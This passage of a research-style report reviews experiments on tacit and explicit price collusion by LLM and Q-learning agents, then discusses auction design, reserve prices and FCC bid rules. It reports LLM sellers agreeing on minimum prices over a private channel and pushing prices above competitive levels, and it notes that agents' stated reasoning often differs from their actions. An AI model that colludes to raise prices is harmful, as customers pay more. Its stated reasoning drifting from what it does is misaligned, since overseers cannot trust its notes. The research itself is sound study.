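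Keppo and colleagues used a smaller open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods. Two patient agents, told to value future profits, settled at $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current period settled at $1.47. A pair with one agent of each type settled at $1.62. When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, the average price fell to $1.58. In the run they describe, the agent without the data stayed at about $1.60 and its rival undercut it by five cents.

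Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers and report that collusion broke down when there were five. They measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so both benchmarks in the table are recalculated from the demand formula. The last column shows the collusion index on prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Index on prices |
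|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.26 |

With five sellers, prices never settled, and $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final period. It is only 3 per cent above $1.47 but about 15 per cent above the right benchmark, which is the price five competing sellers would charge. Adding sellers beyond the third did lower prices, but not to that level.

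High prices can also occur without successful collusion. Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, and two patient agents settled at $2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price and also far above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge $2.31, each earns $239 a period, a collusion index of only 0.14. Customers lose a great deal at this price, but the sellers gain very little. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents settled at $1.05, below the competitive price and barely above cost.

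### Markets that mix models from different developers

Competing firms may well buy their agents from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this situation with four sellers and small, cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run, and measured the last 50 periods. The competitive price in this market is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

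| Sellers | Collusion index (profits) | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
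| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The four GPT sellers have a negative index because most of their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Lee therefore recommends reporting prices alongside profits.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect depended on which models were present. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 in every run and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stayed at the level they had reached, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. The market with one seller of each kind came closest to competition, but it included a GPT seller, and GPT sellers kept most markets from settling, so its result may be due more to that model than to diversity. None of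 the differences for individual pairs of models remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

In markets of Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers did more to keep prices high, but the DeepSeek sellers profited more. Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and had a collusion index of 0.59, while DeepSeek sellers charged $1.79 and had an index of 0.87. After period 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. They retaliated far less readily than USWest did against McLeod, which casts doubt on the idea that the threat of punishment keeps prices high in these markets.

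Keppo and colleagues also found that a difference in model size affected prices less than a difference in the type of algorithm. Their 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version of it took longer to settle than two equal models but reached almost the same price, $1.78. When they paired an LLM agent with a Q-learning agent, prices never settled, and ended at $1.51 if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and $1.58 if it was still learning.

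### Double auctions and private messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers traded for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In the basic version, the sellers could message one another every round. In other versions, the researchers removed the messages, changed the model behind the sellers, or put the sellers under pressure.

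| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages (basic version) | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| All sellers GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 |
| All sellers Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages and a warning of monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
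| Messages, pressure and a warning | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together. Another language model scored the sellers' reasoning for signs of coordination and gave higher scores to those with messages. These sellers nevertheless earned less on average, though the uncertainty ranges for profit overlap. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that they earned less because they made fewer trades, roughly 43 out of a possible 150, compared with 79 without messages. They lost sales by holding out for a better price, and each lost sale wasted $20 of possible gains from trade.

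Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand, so a price slightly above or below $90 is weak evidence for or against collusion. The effect was much larger in the pressure condition, where the chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins and the average price rose to about $96. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, such a threat could make each seller hold out for a higher price without any coordination.

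Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a clearer case of explicit collusion. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic published no price or profit figures for this experiment, so readers can't compare the effect of the private channel with that of the public board.

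### Three causes of high prices

Matching prices at a high level look like a cartel, but the experiments point to three different causes.

The first is learned punishment. Sellers keep the price up because rivals would respond to a cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. This fits economists' definition of tacit collusion, and the Q-learning sellers are the best example.

Prices can also stay high because an agent never learns that it could earn more by undercutting its rivals. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning agents restricted their output and so raised prices. Agents with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more, although they could not punish rivals or be deterred by punishment.

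Tran and Yu found the same pattern among Q-learning agents in a simulated financial market. The agents traded cautiously, much as a cartel would. When one traded more aggressively, it gained and the other did not react. Random price movements had made some aggressive trades look bad early on, so the agents had stopped trying them.

LLM agents can fail in a distinctive way, by settling on a convenient number. In 4 of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini sellers, all four sellers kept their opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Tran and Yu tested for such habits by multiplying every amount of money in the market by ten. Competitors and cartels would both multiply their prices by ten, leaving the index unchanged. But the index changed for six of the seven combinations of model and reasoning setting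 they tested this way.

The third cause is that similar models reason alike. Copies of one model with the same history tend to choose the same price, so none undercuts the others, even without threats. In an Anthropic experiment outside markets, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of software work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Similarity can also hide the benefit of undercutting. Suppose two sellers that are copies of the same agent each charge $1.92 and earn $337. If only one cuts its price to $1.80, it earns $387. If both make the cut in the same period, each earns $327, and both may conclude that cutting prices doesn't pay. But similarity doesn't always favour high prices. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray, the agents all betrayed one another at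 the same time and their rewards collapsed.

### Forcing one agent to cut its price

Cramton and Schwartz had to infer retaliation from the bids, because nobody could rerun the auction to see what McLeod would have done without the bid on Waterloo. A market of software sellers can be rerun. Tran and Yu copy a market while it is running, including each agent's notes and the random numbers that will influence its later choices. In the copy, they replace one seller's price for one period, usually with a price 10 per cent lower. Both versions then continue, and any later difference between them comes from that change.

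Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the test forces one down to $1.63. If the rival then charges $1.63 in the copy and $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, so its response is 1. The table shows how the cut changes the first seller's profit, using the demand formula with 1,000 potential customers. It assumes that the first seller returns to $1.81 after one period, that the rival's response also lasts one period, and that future profits are not discounted.

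| Rival's response | Rival's next price | Gain from the cut | Change in the next period | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the cut) | $1.81 | +$39 | $0 | +$39 |
| 0.4 (follows part of it) | $1.74 | +$39 | −$39 | $0 |
| 1 (matches it) | $1.63 | +$39 | −$98 | −$59 |
| 1.3 (goes further) | $1.58 | +$39 | −$127 | −$87 |

In this market, a seller who cares only about today's profit should match between 0.29 and 0.44 of a rival's price cut, so a response of 0.4 is not punishment. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this baseline. They also check whether the rival's cut was profitable, but as the table shows, an ordinary competitive response can eliminate the gain too.

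Past prices are poor evidence that agents are punishing rivals. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to lower prices after a rival did, which is consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model told to consider only the current period, which had no reason to punish.

If punishment keeps prices high, the rival responds by more than the baseline and the cut loses money. If the agents have failed to learn, the rival ignores the cut or follows it weakly, and the cut is usually profitable. Similar models can also produce this second result, because the forced cut makes one copy act differently and the other may have no response to it. To distinguish similarity from failure to learn, a tester also has to replace or remove the agent's rival. An agent that charges the same high price against a different model, or with no rival at all, has its own tendency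 to price high. If its price falls when a different model replaces its copy, the similarity probably helped keep the price up.

### What the test found

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mostly a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, against three kinds of rival. Agents that trained against copies of themselves learned to charge 50 cents above cost, about the competitive price, and ignored what the rival did.

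Other agents trained against a program that always copied their last price, and they learned to charge $2.00, twice the cost. When Tran and Yu paired such an agent with a copy of itself, both charged $2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Yet neither agent responded when the other was forced to cut its price, and a 10 per cent cut raised the profit of the agent that made it. Each agent had learned to avoid price cuts because the program would copy them, but it had not learned to punish a rival's cuts. The pair therefore kept prices high even though neither would have punished the other for a cut.

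The last group trained against a program that repeatedly undercut them, and learned to match cuts. Paired with copies of themselves, these agents also charged $2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but when one was forced to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other matched the cut in full and the cut lost money. Without the forced cut, an observer could not have told the two pairs apart by their prices or profits.

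This enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them. The agents never learned to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting program, because they tried one only 5 to 23 times in the roughly 40,000 responses of each run. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the agents learned to wage them, but mostly in the situations where they had been forced to.

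Of the nine combinations of model and instructions that Tran and Yu tested without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, against a baseline of 0.37. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report that their own findings hold for GPT-5.2. The two results are hard to compare directly, because Tran and Yu's sessions lasted 100 to 150 periods rather than 300, and prices in two of them were still falling at period 100.

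What agents write is a poor guide to what they will do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate, but open models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent and did not retaliate. Each GPT-4 agent in Fish and colleagues' study may therefore have kept its price high to avoid a price war that the other would never have started. This remains a guess because nobody has run the forced-deviation test on GPT-4.

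An agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts would also pass a test with one small cut. The tester needs a market and agents that can be copied, and commercial models do not always give the same answer twice, which makes the measurements noisier. With OpenAI's models, copies of an undisturbed market agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent of responses.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If punishment keeps the price high, a market designer can make price cuts harder to see, make retaliation more expensive or bring in more sellers. Keppo and colleagues' results with unequal data suggest that hiding past prices can work, although they hid those prices from only one of the two sellers.

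Hiding prices has no effect on an agent that already ignores them. An agent that has failed to learn needs better information about demand or a better way of learning. In Tran and Yu's financial market, the agents stopped being overly cautious when they also updated the scores of trades they had not made. New competitors may also solve this problem, since a seller that undercuts the others will profit without being punished. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that miss obvious profits, but that could take a while if every program on sale has the same weakness.

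Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers address the problem of similar models by encouraging competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. But a rule that only required different suppliers could backfire. In Lee's results, Gemini and Claude together came closer to the monopoly profit than either did alone, so a designer would have to test the particular combination.

The wrong remedy can do harm. If a designer hides prices to stop a punishment that doesn't exist, honest sellers lose information they could have used to compete. A ban on agreements has no effect on agents that have made none. The law has another difficulty in markets like Lee's, where a regulator looking for the seller that led prices up would find one of those that gained least.

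### The sceptical case

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) argues that Q-learning often fails to meet the conditions for a cartel risk in practice. The algorithm learns collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm, and the experiments assume that competitors have committed to the same algorithm. Another objection is that the test markets are too simple, with a few fixed sellers and stable demand.

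The point about time applies strongly to Q-learning. A seller that changed its price once a day would need more than 800 years to complete 300,000 periods. At one change a minute, it would need about seven months and would lose money on random prices for much of that time. LLM agents need far fewer periods. Keppo and colleagues' pairs of patient agents took 195 periods on average to meet the test for a settled price, which required 100 consecutive periods of similar prices. Lee's Claude sellers settled within 10 to 15 periods.

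The agents quickly reach a high price, however, but usually not one protected by the threat of punishment. In Tran and Yu's experiments, Q-learning agents learned to use price wars as a deterrent in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount, they learned this in only one run of 50. The sceptics are therefore still largely right that learning to enforce a cartel takes a long time. But customers are not safe in the meantime, because they pay the same high price whatever its cause.

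The objection about identical agents has held up less well. Fish and colleagues found high prices between different kinds of pricing agent. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini with Claude came close to the monopoly profit and Gemini with DeepSeek reached an index of 0.73, but the other five combinations stayed at 0.35 or below. Other differences between sellers seem to protect buyers, especially when a patient seller faces a short-sighted one or an LLM faces a Q-learning agent. Besides, competitors may use the same model because it is popular, without any commitment to one another.

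The best reason for caution about these results is still that the markets are simple. In Lee's and in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the same sellers stay for the whole run, so high prices cannot attract new competitors. Demand never changes, and customers are represented by a formula that does not include bargaining or waiting. When Agrawal and colleagues added buyers who could refuse a bad offer, sellers who talked to one another asked higher prices and seemed to earn less.

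Evidence from real markets is limited but points the other way. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose where both firms in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. Those programs were not LLM agents, and we cannot tell from the margins alone whether the stations were punishing each other's price cuts or had stopped making them.

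## Choosing the auction format, the lots and the reserve prices

Whoever sets up a market decides how bidders submit bids, what they bid for and the lowest price the seller will take. Even without forbidding collusion, these choices affect how much a bidder gains by breaking a collusive arrangement and how soon the others can punish that bidder.

### How a cheating bidder fares in each format

In an open ascending auction, bidders raise the price in public until only one bidder remains. In a sealed first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The Anglo-Dutch auction starts as an ascending auction. When two bidders are left, they make sealed final bids no lower than the price already reached, and the winner pays its own bid.

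Suppose a licence is worth $100 to Alpha and $90 to Beta, and they have agreed that Alpha will win it for $20. The table shows what happens if Beta cheats.

| Format | Alpha's bid under the arrangement | Beta's profit from cheating | When Alpha can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | $20, and more if challenged | None, because Alpha outbids it | At once |
| Sealed second-price | $100 (it pays Beta's bid of $20) | −$10, because Beta must pay $100 | No response needed |
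| Sealed first-price | $20 | $69, by bidding $21 | In the next auction, if there is one |
| Anglo-Dutch | $20 in the sealed stage | $69, by bidding $21 | In the next auction, if there is one |

If the two firms meet again and again, they can take turns to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, calculate how patient they must be. Let each item be worth 1 to either firm, and let the winner pay almost nothing. In a first-price auction, the firm whose turn it is to lose can bid slightly more than its rival and earn about 1. The two then compete for ever and earn nothing. If it waits instead, it earns 1 in the next auction and in every second auction after that, which is worth d/(1 − d²) today. Waiting pays if

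d/(1 − d²) ≥ 1, that is, if d ≥ 0.62

When colluding firms take turns winning second-price auctions, the firm whose turn it is bids its full value. Any other firm that outbid it would have to pay that amount and would gain nothing by cheating, so even firms that don't care about the future can take turns. By this reasoning, collusion is hardest in sealed first-price auctions.

### The case for sealed bids and the reply

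Klemperer argues that an auction should mainly be designed to attract bidders and prevent collusion, and that ascending auctions are often bad at both. The early rounds let bidders signal how to divide the licences. Weaker firms may also stay away, because the firm that values the licences most can always outbid them and they would waste the money spent preparing a bid. With sealed bids, a strong firm has to guess how little it can safely offer, so a weak firm sometimes wins.

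Sealed bidding can be less efficient than open bidding. If Alpha values the licence more than Beta but offers only $55 in the hope of a bargain, Beta wins it with an offer of $60. The Anglo-Dutch auction reduces this risk because its sealed stage begins only after the open stage has eliminated all but two bidders.

Sealed bids also do little to prevent collusion when bidders can talk to one another. *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, by Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, cites laboratory experiments in which participants in sealed-bid markets colluded quite effectively once they could communicate.

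Defenders of open bidding argue that firms learn from seeing each other's bids. Suppose a licence will earn any owner $100 million, but three firms, not knowing this, estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The firm with the highest estimate is likely to win and pay too much, which is known as the winner's curse. A careful firm in a sealed auction protects itself by bidding well below its estimate. In an open auction, it can see how much its rivals are willing to bid. *Auctioning Many Divisible Goods* (Ausubel and Cramton, 2004) explains that this lets firms bid more aggressively.

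Open bidding also helps firms that want licences for neighbouring areas. If licences for North and South are worth $50 each alone but $160 together, a firm that bids $70 for each in a sealed auction loses $20 when it wins only one. In an ascending auction, the firm can watch both prices and change its plans, though it can still end up with only one licence.

Supporters of ascending auctions and supporters of sealed bids agree more than they seem to. In *Ascending auctions*, Cramton (1998) favours sealed bids where competition is weak or some bidders are known to be stronger than others, and expects ascending auctions to do better elsewhere. Klemperer (2000), who advised the British government on its sale of mobile phone licences that year, considered an ascending auction ideal for it. Britain offered five licences, had four established operators and allowed each bidder only one licence. At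 least one licence therefore had to go to a newcomer, and the established firms had no simple way to divide the rest.

### Two bidders, two units and a price of zero

Demand reduction alone can leave the seller with no revenue, as in Cramton and Schwartz's case of two bidders and two identical units. Suppose the seller uses a clock auction, in which the price rises from zero until the bidders want only two units in total, and both units sell at that price. Alpha values each unit at $80. Beta's value for each unit is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100, and Alpha doesn't know it.

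Suppose Beta asks for one unit from the start. If Alpha also asks for one, the auction ends immediately and Alpha earns $80. Alpha could instead ask for two and wait for Beta to give up. There is an 80 per cent chance that Beta's value is below $80. In those cases, Beta gives up at $40 on average, and Alpha earns an average of $40 on each of two units, for a total of $80. In the other 20 per cent, Alpha reaches its own limit and earns nothing. Alpha therefore earns an average of 0.8 × $80 = $64 by waiting, which is less than the $80 it earns by settling for one unit.

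Holding out for a while doesn't help either. If Alpha asks for two units until the price reaches p dollars and then drops to one, its expected profit in dollars is

80 − 0.2p

This is highest when p is zero. Beta faces the same kind of choice, so each bidder asks for one unit and the seller receives nothing. If Beta values each unit at $60, full competition would have given both units to Alpha, who values them more, and brought the seller $120.

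An ascending format makes this outcome hard to avoid because each bidder can defend its unit. In a sealed-bid auction where winners pay what they bid, if Beta offered $1 for one unit, Alpha could offer $2 for each of two and earn $156, instead of the $79 it would earn by settling for one unit at $1. To protect its unit, Beta would have to bid more, which would raise prices. In the clock auction, Beta can see the price rising and keep asking for its unit. Each bidder can also see at once whether the other has cut its demand.

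Sealing the bids does not by itself prevent collusion if all winners pay the same price. In a sealed uniform-price auction, that price can be the highest losing bid. If Beta bids its full value for one unit and zero for the other, Alpha would have to pay Beta's full value for each unit to win both, so it again does better to take one unit for nothing. Klemperer considers both uniform-price and ascending auctions particularly vulnerable to collusion.

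### Lots and bidders

Two equally strong firms can easily find a fair split of an even number of identical lots, as the two large German operators did with ten blocks in 1999. An odd number leaves one lot over, which gives both firms a reason to keep bidding. If there are three lots, each worth $80 to either firm, both would rather win two at any price below $40 per lot than win one for free.

The seller could also combine everything into a single lot, so that bidders have nothing to divide. If Alpha and Beta have to bid for both units together, Beta will bid up to $120 and Alpha will have to beat that. But a single large lot excludes firms that need or can afford only part of it, and firms that meet regularly can still take turns winning. Many small lots attract small firms, but they also give bidders more ways to divide the lots among themselves and more places to retaliate, as the FCC's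 493 markets did.

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's laboratory auctions show that the number of bidders matters. They observed 120 separate markets, each with a fixed group of two or five people. The bidders competed for two objects, each worth a random amount from 1 to 100 to each bidder, and in some markets a bidder who won both received a bonus of 50 or 101. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk called a market collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive price without a bonus.

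| Bidders | Bonus for owning both | Experience | Collusive markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None | 3 of 30 |
| 2 | None | One earlier session | 10 of 18 |
| 2 | 50 | None | 5 of 16 |
| 2 | 101 | None | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 101 | One earlier session with 2 bidders | 2 of 11 |
| 5 | Any | Any | None |

Prices averaged 36 per cent below the competitive level among experienced pairs without a bonus, but almost 2 per cent above it in groups of five without a bonus. The type of experience mattered too. Collusion occurred in 7 of the 12 pairs without a bonus in which both members had previously bid in a two-person market. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk suggest that people who had bid in groups of five had seen little except competition and so were less likely to try anything else.

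The large bonus made collusion rare, because a pair that splits the objects loses the bonus. A seller could therefore discourage splitting by designing lots that are worth much more together, although bidders can still keep the bonus by taking turns. The experiment had no groups of three or four bidders, so we don't know at what group size between two and five collusion stops. It also used only ascending auctions, so we can't tell from it how much sealed bids would have helped.

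### Reserve prices

A reserve price limits what colluders can gain, because they can't push the price below it. Suppose a seller offers one licence to two bidders, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If they collude, the bidder with the higher value buys the licence at the reserve price.

| Reserve price | Average revenue if they compete | Average revenue if they collude | Chance that the licence stays unsold |
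|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $33 | $0 | 0% |
| $30 | $39 | $27 | 9% |
| $50 | $42 | $38 | 25% |
| $80 | $29 | $29 | 64% |

Collusion costs the seller an average of $33 with no reserve and about $4 with a reserve of $50. A seller who is certain that the bidders will collude does best with a reserve of about $58.

With a reserve of $80, collusion makes almost no difference to revenue, but the seller earns less than it would from competing bidders with no reserve. The licence also stays unsold almost two times in three, and nobody can use it until the next sale. A government that cares more about phone service than revenue should therefore choose a lower reserve than these figures suggest. To set a reserve, the seller also has to know roughly what bidders will pay, which is difficult for something new.

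Attracting another bidder can raise revenue more than setting the best reserve. With three competing bidders and no reserve, average revenue in this example rises to $50. Bulow and Klemperer proved a general version of this result in 1996, but their proof assumes that the bidders compete. A third bidder who joins the collusion adds much less revenue, so a reserve is useful protection even in a sale that attracts several firms.

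### Why learning agents reversed the ranking

Auction theorists have worried more about collusion in second-price auctions than in first-price ones, as *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite with Q-learning agents. Two agents bid in up to a million consecutive auctions for an item worth $1 to each of them. They could bid any multiple of 5 cents from $0.05 to $0.95, and their only record of earlier bids was the score they gave each possible bid. Over 1,000 runs, the seller's average revenue per auction settled at $0.95 in second-price auctions and $0.24 in first-price auctions.

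Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what an agent learns after it wins. In a second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, so it has no reason to lower its own. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it learns to bid just one step above its rival, and both agents' bids fall.

Suppose both bid $0.30. Each wins half the time and earns $0.35 on average. One then tries $0.35, wins every auction and earns $0.65. The other starts losing, tries other bids and eventually also settles on $0.35. Each now earns only $0.325 on average, less than it remembers earning at $0.30. If both try the lower bid again at about the same time, they return to it. The bids keep cycling at a low level, although neither agent has learned to punish the other.

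To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz biased the agents toward trying low bids, after which bids tended to end up below the competitive level in both formats. They also ruled out some other explanations. For example, starting the agents at low bids did not keep second-price auctions collusive once the agents experimented enough.

Banchio and Skrzypacz then told the bidders after each first-price auction the lowest bid that would have won. The agents used this to update the score of every possible bid, including those they had not made. An agent bidding $0.35 could now see that $0.30 would have lost, so it had no reason to go back to $0.30. Bids rose to about $0.90. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents that remember recent bids could use the information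 to coordinate.

The other remedies helped less. A reserve price of $0.20 removed the lowest bids but barely changed the rest of the pattern. Adding a third agent made low bidding harder to sustain, but low bids returned when the agents put more weight on future profit.

### Tests with other bidding agents

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) checked whether the ranking of formats holds for other algorithms and settings. Besides Q-learning agents, the simulations included two types that learn which bid works best for a given estimate of the item's value (LinUCB and Thompson Sampling). They also included pacing agents, which spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as the bidding software on large advertising platforms does. The table gives changes in revenue as a share of the average.

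| Bidding agents | First-price compared with second-price | Four bidders compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | No significant difference | +21% |
| Q-learning, varying values | −12% | +24% |
| LinUCB | −21% | +57% |
| Thompson Sampling | −9% | +21% |
| Pacing | Higher | Higher |

The result for Q-learning with fixed values shows that the large gap Banchio and Skrzypacz found depends on how the agents are set up. It does not refute their finding, because it is an average over many settings, and in half of them the agents gave no weight to future profit. The ranking reverses for pacing agents, which bid low to make their budgets last. Their low bids can look like collusion in the records, but a seller who responded by switching to second-price auctions would lose revenue.

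Rawat's results also raise doubts about the feedback remedy. Among Q-learning agents with fixed values, those that updated every score after each auction brought the seller about 9 per cent less on average than those that updated only the score of the bid they had made. Banchio and Skrzypacz's explanation predicts the opposite. Agents that could see the previous winning bid brought in about 4 per cent more on average, so showing them that bid did not cause the feared loss of revenue.

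The effect of a reserve price also depended on the setting. A reserve price raised revenue by about 6 per cent with Q-learning agents whose values were fixed, and lowered it by about 19 per cent with Thompson Sampling agents whose values varied. Only the finding that more bidders brought more revenue held for every type of agent.

LLM agents can also bid low despite the feedback. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in 300 consecutive first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both, and told them after each auction what bid would have been enough to win. They tested two versions of the instructions, with 12 runs of each. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value per auction on average, which left the seller with about 77 per cent. When the instructions instead mentioned that higher bids win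 more often, the seller received almost 99 per cent. They did not run the auctions without feedback or in a second-price format, so the feedback may have reduced low bidding without preventing it.

Studies of LLM bidders in other formats provide little evidence about collusion so far. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests three LLM bidders in sealed second-price and ascending clock auctions, but each auction is a one-off, so the bidders cannot reward or punish one another in a later auction.

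Another approach is to choose the agents instead of the format. Nisan and Zerah (2026) proved in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a broad class of learning agents ends up at competitive prices in the two-seller pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used. The class consists of agents that learn to stop choosing any action that has almost always earned less than some other action. For example, if $1.60 would nearly always have earned more than $1.90 in the same period, such an agent drops $1.90. Its rival does the same, and the process repeats at lower prices until both are close to the competitive price.

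The guarantee holds even for agents that remember a limited number of past situations. It fails for Q-learning agents because they will accept a lower profit now for a higher one later, which most principals want their agents to be able to do. The proof applies to pricing rather than auctions, and it requires both sellers to use agents from the class it covers. The result is therefore most useful to a platform that supplies the pricing software itself.

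### Matching the format to the market

In a one-off sale, bidders can collude tacitly only if they can signal and punish before the sale ends. If serious bidders barely outnumber the lots, or one firm is clearly the strongest, a sealed first-price or Anglo-Dutch auction is safer. If there are many bidders who are unsure what the licences are worth or want to combine them, an ascending auction is better, with a reserve price and limits on what bidders can say and see. Banchio and Skrzypacz's results matter little for a one-off sale, because their agents needed a very long series of auctions to learn. However, an LLM agent may bid low from the start because of its instructions.

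In repeated procurement, the reserve is the most the buyer will pay. Suppliers who can remember past results may take turns winning, which is easier in second-price and ascending auctions, so sealed first-price bids are the natural choice. Holding fewer, larger auctions has limited benefit. If suppliers value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, contracts would have to last about four and a half years to bring d, the discount factor between auctions, down to the threshold of 0.62.

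The evidence leans towards second-price auctions when bidders are simple agents that learn by trial and error, and towards first-price auctions when they are pacing agents. A buyer often won't know which agents its suppliers use and may face several kinds. In that case, the buyer has more to gain from finding additional suppliers than from fine-tuning the format.

Repeated auctions can attract few bidders, as on e-NAM, India's online market for farm produce. In *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency*, Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026) studied its ascending auctions, in which only approved traders may bid. Of the 15 bitter gourd auctions they summarise, 14 received four bids or fewer. They conclude that traders coordinate through their bids, but they did not have the full bidding histories, so their evidence is much weaker than the FCC's records. The market posts no reserve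 price, but sellers can reject the best bid and offer their produce again later. Das and colleagues find that this can delay sales and reduce efficiency.

The choice of format helps the designer least in a continuous market. Sealed orders matched once an hour would let a seller who cuts its price make its sales before any rival can react. But rivals can still retaliate an hour later, and a patient seller gives a loss that soon almost as much weight as an immediate one. Telling agents to be less patient is not a reliable fix either. When Fish and colleagues told their pricing agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price barely changed ($1.685, against $1.689 without the instruction). The designer can still make entry easy for new sellers and have buyers' principals set a firm maximum price for their agents. That maximum works like a reserve price and carries the same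 risk, since an agent whose limit is too low will fail to buy.

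## Limiting what a bid can say

In the 1996–97 auction, bidders could type any whole-dollar amount above the minimum, so USWest was able to identify a market by putting its number in the last digits of a $313,378 bid. In response, the FCC stopped letting bidders type amounts. It has since restricted bid withdrawals as well, and in its clock auctions the bidding system proposes the prices.

### From typed amounts to a click box

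On 28 October 1997 the FCC opened Auction 16, a sale of 525 mobile radio licences, with a new feature called click-box bidding. Gregson (1997), in *`No-Nonsense' Auction to Start*, explained that the FCC would post one price per market in each round, which bidders would accept or not. The FCC wanted to stop bidders from signalling through trailing digits and from making typing errors. Bajari and Yeo recount that several bidders in earlier auctions had added an extra zero to their bids.

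A single posted price also rules out jump bids, which exceed the minimum by a wide margin. In an order on its auction rules, the FCC argued that a jump bid hides how many rivals would have paid the prices in between, so other bidders may bid too cautiously for fear of the winner's curse. NextWave replied that bidders learn something about one another from jump bids, and that banning them could lengthen auctions. The FCC answered that it could hold more rounds per day.

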